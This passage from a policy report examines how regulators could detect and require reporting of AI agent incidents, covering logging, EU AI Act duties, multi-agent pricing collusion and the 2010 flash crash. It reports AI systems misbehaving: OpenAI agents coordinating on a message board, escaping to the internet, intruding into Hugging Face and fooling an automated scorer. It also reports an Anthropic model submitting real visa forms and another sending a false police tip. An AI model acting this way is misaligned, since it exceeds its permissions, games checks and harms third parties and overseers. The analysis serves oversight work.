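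Logs also have to remain intact through an incident. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing them so that any unauthorised change can be detected, and recording who has viewed them. For agents, it would be wise to keep a copy that the agent cannot reach and that staff cannot erase by accident, as OpenAI's staff did with the message board.

These records can compromise privacy. The hospital's log would contain patients' names and appointments, and perhaps the reasons for them. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya's finding that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, and that their promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names offers limited protection. Researchers have repeatedly recovered personal information from supposedly anonymous data, and even an agent identifier can reveal who its user is when it appears in an incident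 report alongside times and details of what the agent did. Combining many records into totals protects people better, but makes it impossible to reconstruct a single event.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only necessary data and setting rules for deleting it, but admit that this conflicts with keeping enough to trace an incident. A reasonable compromise is for companies to keep full logs for a limited time under strict controls, and for regulators to see totals routinely and open the full logs only for a specific event. The time limit should be long enough for companies to discover unexpected behaviour. OpenAI took 68 days to understand what its agents had begun doing on 12 May, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first traces before it knew to look for them.

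### Complaints, outside researchers and whistleblowers

Some harm doesn't show up in the provider's systems. If the hospital's agent gives certain patients later appointments than they need, every action in its log may look normal, and the hospital may find out only when patients complain. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some incidents, especially those that affect many people slightly, can be detected only through such reports.

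Complaints are also fairly trustworthy. In the Microsoft data, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors reported. But people were worse at identifying the source of a problem. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of people's reports to a different team, compared with 9.3% of reports from monitors, which attach diagnostic details automatically. A regulator should therefore take a complaint seriously as evidence of a problem, but not rely on it to identify the cause.

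In the EU, anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which also polices ordinary product safety. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider to the AI Office. The AI Act does not give individuals a right to sue, although other EU laws may. Many victims will not know that an AI system was involved, and others will not know whom to tell. At one of the NIST workshops, a participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Public incident databases accept some of these reports, but they rely heavily on news coverage and so miss harm that journalists do not cover.

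Outside researchers can look for problems before they cause harm, but what they find depends on what they can see. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Eight of the 11 developers surveyed by Sidhu and colleagues clearly offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, but the company running the programme learns of a flaw first and may be the only one that does. The AI Act provides some independent routes. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts to help it supervise a system. Unlike METR at OpenAI, these experts would not have to work on the company's terms.

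Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew and did nothing about, which complaints and outside research are unlikely to uncover. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, and the public learned of that sighting three months later, from OpenAI. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this does little for an employee who has seen an agent do something alarming and cannot say which rule it broke. Companies' own reporting channels could cover such cases, but only four of the 11 developers clearly describe a way for staff to escalate concerns.

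### Whether the AI Act looks too early

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too much on reports that companies make before a system goes on the market. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after release. Information that was accurate when submitted may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent does a year later. Providers do have to update their risk assessments, but they can usually do so through periodic reports. Evaluations under the Act are also supposed to match the "state of the art", a standard that regulators can hardly enforce without knowing what current agents can do. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend continuing visibility into how agents behave in practice.

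The Act does, however, require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which it calls post-market monitoring. The current text of *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. As written, this duty is close to what Gardhouse and colleagues want.

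However, the data goes to the provider, and Article 72 does not require the provider to send the results to the authorities. They can demand the monitoring plan, which is part of the provider's technical documentation. The main exception is serious incidents, which providers have a separate duty to report. Article 72 also does not oblige deployers to hand over their data, and refers only to data that they "may" provide. Although the claim that the Act focuses mainly on the period before release is wrong about what providers must do, it is largely accurate about what regulators routinely see.

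Regulators can inspect AI systems themselves, and a recent amendment has made this easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a coding agent that OpenAI builds on its own GPT models. The AI Office can demand documents and inspect premises on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can also order companies to preserve data and give it access to their systems. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that authorities have extensive investigative powers. But inspectors need some sign of a problem before they can investigate it, and nobody outside OpenAI had reason to ask about a message board in May 2026.

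The amendment also divides the evidence between authorities. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same company as the provider. If the hospital had bought its agent from the company that made the model, the AI Office would normally supervise that company while a national authority supervised the hospital. When a national authority suspects a breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than the roughly ten weeks the Hugging Face affair took, up to OpenAI's public admission.

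The post-market monitoring duty is also narrow. It covers only high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent does not necessarily count as one. A general coding agent probably would not. Their example is an agent that trains a company's staff on the job, which may or may not count as a system for vocational education. The duty would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July either, because they were running in an internal test.

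It is also unclear whether the duty applies to anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. They now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. That listing is hard to reconcile with another provision. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The same provision could permanently exempt many agents from the duty, unless adding a tool or changing the model counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply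 by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

Gardhouse and colleagues do not specify what continuing visibility should consist of, and a regulator that received every log would have far more than it could review. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only two of which deal with rules for agents. METR employs 30 people who work almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. It pays research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, whereas senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000.

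A more modest scheme would have providers regularly send the regulator a few totals for each version of an agent: how many runs it did, how many alerts the monitors raised, how many of those alerts people confirmed, and how many failures were found some other way. These figures would contain little personal information, and a small team could read them. They would also include the number of runs, which was missing from the published counts of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

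## Spotting behaviour that arises between systems

Even accurate totals from every provider would miss harm that arises only when their systems interact. Each system can do what its developer intended and pass its tests while together they overcharge customers or disrupt a market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three such failures: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion between agents that ought to compete. The paper notes that developers test today's systems in isolation, where none of these can occur.

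Miscoordination can go on for a long time. The World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* describes a study of the bots that Wikipedia's editors use to tidy articles. The study found pairs of bots that had been undoing each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing, although every bot was meant to improve the encyclopaedia and its code was public. Bots on the German edition worked together much better than those on the Portuguese one, under more or less the same rules. The researchers attributed this to differences between the people who ran them.

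### Two pricing rules and a $23.7 million book

In spring 2011 a biologist looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, found two new copies on Amazon, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. His colleague Eisen followed the prices for several days and worked out both sellers' rules, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

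Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It therefore had to charge more than profnath. But each round of the two rules multiplies the price by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

which is growth of about 27%. A price that starts at $100 stands at $100 \times 1.268^n$ dollars after *n* rounds. It passes $23 million when $1.268^n$ reaches 230,000:

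$$n = \frac{\ln 230{,}000}{\ln 1.268} \approx \frac{12.35}{0.237} \approx 52$$

At one round a day, that takes about 52 days.

An examiner who tested each seller's software against a rival with a fixed price of $100 would find nothing wrong. Profnath's price would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. When the two programs respond to each other, both prices keep rising because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, and neither program contains that product. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

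A price cap in either program would have stopped the growth. With a limit of $200 in bordeebook's software, its price would have stopped at $200 and profnath's at $199.66. A cap works even if whoever sets it doesn't know the other seller's rule. Neither seller had one, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

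The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that Amazon allowed sellers to use software that follows competitors' prices. Amazon held both sets of prices. If the spiral began near $100, an alert for any item whose price had risen tenfold in a month would have gone off after about ten days, when the book was priced at roughly $1,000.

### The flash crash of 2010

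The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more systems and much more money. US share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length from the official investigation by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then passed them among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only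 about 200 more than they started with, according to investigators' figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

This could create a feedback loop, because the program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. The program was set to sell 9% of recent volume, so its own sales alone would have made it sell faster if each contract it sold had changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

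CME Group, which runs the exchange, records that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, during which people could still place or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb.

Meanwhile, the fall had spread to shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many trading firms' systems then reached their safety thresholds and held back from buying. Such a threshold protects the firm that sets it, but with so many firms holding back at once, sellers could find hardly any buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at less than a penny a share.

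Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account's trades in the E-mini for that day and the three days before. They found that the fastest traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. A supervisor watching one of these firms might have seen nothing unusual. The weakness showed only when the researchers added the accounts together. The short-term intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Some details are still in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would sell immediately at the going price, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that half of its orders were of this kind.

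The trading firms' safeguards acted together because they all responded to the same fall in prices. Agents that run on copies of one model have much more in common. Suppose ten hospitals use scheduling agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is $0.01^{10}$, so it will never happen in practice. If the agents are copies that all fail on the same trigger, such as a new date format, all ten fail together about one day in a hundred. Each hospital's records would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases, and so would the provider's average.

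### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The Amazon sellers wrote their rules by hand. Software that learns its own rules can reach high prices less obviously, through tacit collusion. Competitors keep prices high without any agreement because each has learned that a price cut will provoke the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would do this in a simulated market.

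Two firms each chose from 15 prices, again and again. Each firm's algorithm kept a table with an estimated value *Q* for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After charging price *a* in situation *s* and earning a profit $\pi$, it revised one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

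Here $\alpha$ sets how far one result shifts the estimate, $\delta$ is the weight on future profit, and $s'$ is the new situation. The algorithm chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value. It had no instruction to cooperate and no way to send messages, and the formula does not include its rival's profit.

The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

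$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit, $\pi^{N}$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^{M}$ the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and across a wide range of settings $\Delta$ came out between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

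High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To test this, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, prices were close to the competitive level. These results are strong evidence of collusion within the simulation.

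The weak point of this result is how long the algorithms took to settle down, which was 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the settings. A shop that changed its price every minute would need about 19 months, and few markets stay the same for that long. Calvano and colleagues note, however, that prices started to rise much earlier.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a separate article, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and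 how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations in ways that also raised their margins. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since a brand's head office might help to pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only for stations with local competitors. Better demand prediction alone should have helped stations without rivals too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Where every station had adopted, stations also became quicker to match a rival's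 price cut but no quicker to match a rise.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad's 2020 working paper had put it at 9% overall, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. The researchers had no direct evidence of wrongdoing and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between competitors, so they would struggle to act on such findings. In most countries, a station that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law.

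### Groups of language-model agents

Language models have made it less safe to assume that pricing systems will learn to collude slowly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested simulated markets of two to five sellers, all running the same DeepSeek model, with ten runs for each market size. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion, three took 208, and four took 542. Five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. If sellers change their prices hourly, 195 rounds take about eight days and 1,000 rounds take about six weeks, so the failure of five sellers to collude in that time is weak evidence that they never would.

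The agents' instructions also matter, even when they do not mention collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 300-period experiment in which each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own notes from the previous period. Every agent was told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while another encouraged exploration and said that undercutting a rival can increase sales. The experimenters concluded that such harmless-looking wording could substantially change prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts to raise profits. The resulting agents colluded more steadily than those with the original prompts, and continued to do so in simulated markets they had not been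 tuned for. Many businesses would willingly tune their prompts for profit without intending collusion.

Agents can coordinate more easily when they can talk to each other. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers could exchange messages but were not told to cooperate. One would try a higher price and the others would follow, so prices rose step by step.

These experiments all used small artificial markets with no real customers. Real markets have new competitors, sellers with different software, and managers who override it. Such complications may weaken collusion without ending it. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the gain from collusion fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%. The German study suggests that the simulations at least got the direction of the effect right, although nobody knows how closely the stations' programs resembled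 the simulated ones. A regulator could therefore use the experiments to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much customers are overpaying.

One large real case has already occurred on computer networks, when hundreds of OpenAI agents that shared a message board broke into Hugging Face. Because the agents all belonged to OpenAI, the company could in principle see all their messages. Nobody could see them all if the agents came from a dozen providers.

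### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because of how they are built. These systems are complex, with many hidden interactions that operators cannot foresee or follow as they happen. They are also tightly coupled, meaning there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one immediately affects the next and operators have no time to stop it.

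*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applies normal accident theory to AI. Machine-learning systems are opaque, and many act within networks too fast for a human supervisor to step in. Their operators have goals besides safety, and competition pushes them to accept more risk. Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses, because it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. Maas adds that safety devices can cause accidents, since each is another part that can fail or react unexpectedly, and people who trust the device may take more risks.

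Maas calls such accidents inevitable, which is stronger than his argument supports. He accepts that the risk is lower where people act slowly on an AI system's output, as judges do in sentencing, and where everyone involved wants safety, as in healthcare. Perrow also limited his own theory. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that he excluded the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which he blamed on serious management failures. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion was only partly a normal accident. Nobody foresaw that the agents would organise themselves, but staff saw warnings and let the test continue.

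*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research into why some organisations that do dangerous work, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid, have so few accidents. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, investigate every near miss and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, and a small group always watches the whole operation. Teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt work. Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it cannot reach this standard. In one Welsh police force's trials of face recognition, 91% of the alerts were false. Staff checking such alerts at a public event might still meet the standard, but an officer with a body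 camera who faces an armed suspect could not.

High reliability is hard to maintain. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how organisations under competitive pressure get used to breaking safety rules when no disaster follows, and cites a review of 33 studies showing that this happened in every industry examined. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the same kind of drift to reconcile the two theories. Good practice prevents accidents for a time but slowly erodes, until an unusual event requires close coordination that the organisation can no longer provide.

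A more basic difficulty with relying on high reliability here is that a market full of agents from different companies has nobody in charge, unlike an aircraft carrier, which has a captain. Every company could be highly reliable without anyone watching the market as a whole, as the fast traders' ordinary behaviour in 2010 illustrates. Someone outside the companies would have to watch it.

Maas's practical advice applies whether or not accidents are inevitable. He recommends making systems less opaque and less tightly coupled, limiting their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were built for, and encouraging variety in the models people use. The flash crash supports his warning about safety devices, because the trading firms' separate thresholds made the fall in shares worse. The exchange's pause gave buyers time to return, which supports his advice to loosen coupling.

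### What a regulator would need

The harm in these cases was visible to anyone who had data on all the systems involved and looked at the right quantity.

| Case | What each system did | What was visible across systems | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book | Kept a fixed ratio to one rival's price | The price rose 27% a day | Amazon |
| Flash crash | Fast traders followed their usual pattern | Huge volume with hardly any net buying; buy orders almost gone | The exchange |
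| German petrol | Set prices for one station | In small markets, margins rose only where all stations adopted | A public fuel-price register, for the prices |
| Wikipedia bots | Applied their own editing rules | Pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits | Anyone |

Financial supervisors had an advantage in 2010 because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which gave the CFTC the price, quantity, time and account numbers for every trade. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and full findings from 30 September. Kirilenko and colleagues protected confidential data by grouping the accounts into categories before publishing.

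No single exchange handles everything AI agents do. Each provider sees its own agents, while a platform such as Hugging Face sees visits from many companies' agents without knowing whose they are. Reporting laws are similarly limited because they cover one actor at a time. A regulator could ask providers and platforms for a short record in a common format, giving the time, the agent's identifier, its model and version, the service it used and the type of action. The regulator could sensibly start with one sector, such as online retail, where platforms already hold most of this information.

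Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of petrol stations' pricing software to learn whether neighbouring stations use the same program. The same idea would work for AI models. If three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of a sector's agents, the chance that two agents picked at random share a model is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. With ten equally common models, it would be 0.10. Competition authorities already use this sum to measure market concentration, and here it would indicate how many agents might fail together. It would miss other shared causes, such as the contractor behind several of the 2026 test escapes.

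Clark and Ershov also suggest testing pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. An examiner could repeat Calvano's test by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and checking whether the others punish the cut. Testing every combination would be difficult, because twenty products make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different versions and prompts. A regulator would have to focus on the combinations that pooled data shows to be common, then check the simulation against what those agents later do. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real use.

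Circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when a measurement passes a limit, are useful because they work before anyone has found the cause. The exchange's safeguard in 2010, for example, checked only whether the next trades would move the price by more than six points. But the limit has to suit the danger. A rule that froze any price that doubled within a day would never have caught the Amazon book, whose price rose by 27% a day, but a limit on monthly growth would have.

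A pause can also do harm or fail to cover every affected service. The five-second halt in futures trading in 2010 did little damage, but a hospital agent that stops halfway through moving appointments could leave patients with two bookings or none. Some shares kept falling in 2010 after the futures had begun to recover, so operators of connected services would need a way to pause together. Platforms are often better placed than providers to impose a pause because they can block every agent that reaches them, including those running on downloaded models that no provider can switch off.

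## Deciding which events must be reported, and reading the reports

Few regulators have pooled data of that kind. Most depend on companies to report individual events, and the law has to specify in advance which events they must report. A narrow definition leaves out early warnings, such as the sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet in late May 2026, while a broad one brings in more reports than anyone can read. The number of reports is also hard to interpret because it depends on how much people use AI and how much companies disclose, as well as how often systems fail.

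### What the definitions cover

Many databases and proposals use a 2024 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

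California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, has a narrower list. Its "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this roughly as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single event.
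- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

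| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Nobody has to report | None | Not a law |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems, usually to a national authority | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Applicable since August 2026, perhaps to almost nobody |
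| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours (to an appropriate authority) if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

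Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The two EU duties apply to different companies. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used to grade exams. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, give its start date as 2 August 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules makes it unclear whether this duty, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, binds anyone yet. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for not reporting at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

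Article 55 matters more for now. It covers the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, however customers use those models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the article on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

California's reporting duty covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes capable models trained with less. It is also unclear who would report incidents involving a freely downloadable model that someone runs on their own machine. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such models urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available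 models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Someone who released such a worm would be unlikely to report it, and the model's developer might never learn of it.

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. The same month, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than any of the laws. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on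 human oversight. SI, short for "super intelligence", has been the US government's name for AI since September 2026 and does not imply abilities beyond human ones. The definition does not require harm or an outside victim, but it excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. No harm-based law would count this incident, but it fits the federal definition well, and a regulator would want to know about it.

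### Three events under each definition

Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent wipes the appointment records, and a patient who misses treatment dies. The Hugging Face intrusion and a near miss in a laboratory are useful comparisons. In the near miss, an agent under test finds a password that nobody gave it and tries it on the internet gateway, but the password has expired.

| | Hospital agent, patient dies | Intrusion into another firm | Blocked attempt in a laboratory |
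|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | Probably, as harm to property | No, at most a "hazard" |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but perhaps nobody has to report it | Disputed | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Only if it counts as losing control of a frontier model | No, according to California officials | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk |
| US federal guidance | Probably | Yes | Near miss |

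The hospital case, in which a patient died, easily meets the EU's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives "unexpected behaviors" as an example of a malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, and the harm may be indirect. But the scheduling agent's provider has a duty under Article 73 only if the agent is a high-risk system, which it may not be. The company that made the underlying model may have a duty under Article 55, though it might not know the patient existed. In California the outcome depends on what "loss of control" means. The agent had permission to delete records and used it badly, which a court might or might not see as a loss of control.

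Harm spread thinly across many hospitals is even harder to identify as a reportable incident. If the agent gave patients from certain backgrounds later appointments than they needed, it might infringe their fundamental rights. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance counts only infringements that seriously interfere with rights on a large scale. Bias at one hospital might not meet that threshold, and no single hospital could see that the same agent was doing this in fifty others.

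The laboratory near miss is outside the EU definition because it did no harm. That it happened in-house may matter less than companies assume. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. In California, the deception clause could in principle cover such an event, but trying an old password is not obviously deception, and one attempt is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

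### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in a training company's blog post titled *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that the intrusion was reportable.

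The doubt comes from the Act's list of harms. Fischer and Presta explain that the intrusion arguably caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it does not bind companies or courts, so a company that disagreed could decline to report and argue its case later. The stolen code and compromised servers might also count as serious harm to property, though the Act does not say how much damage is serious.

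Small changes to the facts would weaken the duty to report. If the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and left without taking anything, the property argument would mostly disappear. If they had all run on OpenAI's internal prototype, rather than partly on a model it had released, the company could also have disputed that the Act applied. The agents' behaviour, and what a regulator could learn from it, would have been much the same either way.

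OpenAI has already had to make such judgements. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) reports that the company filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, the software repository, or on their use of a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said that the agents had used the repository for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. That would be lawful if the narrow interpretation is right, but it lets the company under investigation decide what the investigator hears first. The AI Office has since judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A ruling in that case could settle what the definition covers.

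California officials were clearer, saying that the intrusion did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It caused no deaths or injuries. METR did find that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which is a sort of deception, but the clause on deception also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the threshold. A high threshold spares the state many minor reports, but it also meant that the year's most instructive AI incident did not have to be reported.

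### When the clock starts

The new state laws shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, which helps only if the company knows about the event. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have saved a few days at most.

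The Hugging Face case is similar. OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion two days after its own alert, within even a 72-hour limit, but ten days after the agents had entered Hugging Face. If the clock had started in late May, when employees first saw something wrong, a fifteen-day limit would have expired in mid-June, weeks before the intrusion. But no binding definition of a reportable event would have covered agents reaching the internet without permission, so the clock would not have started then.

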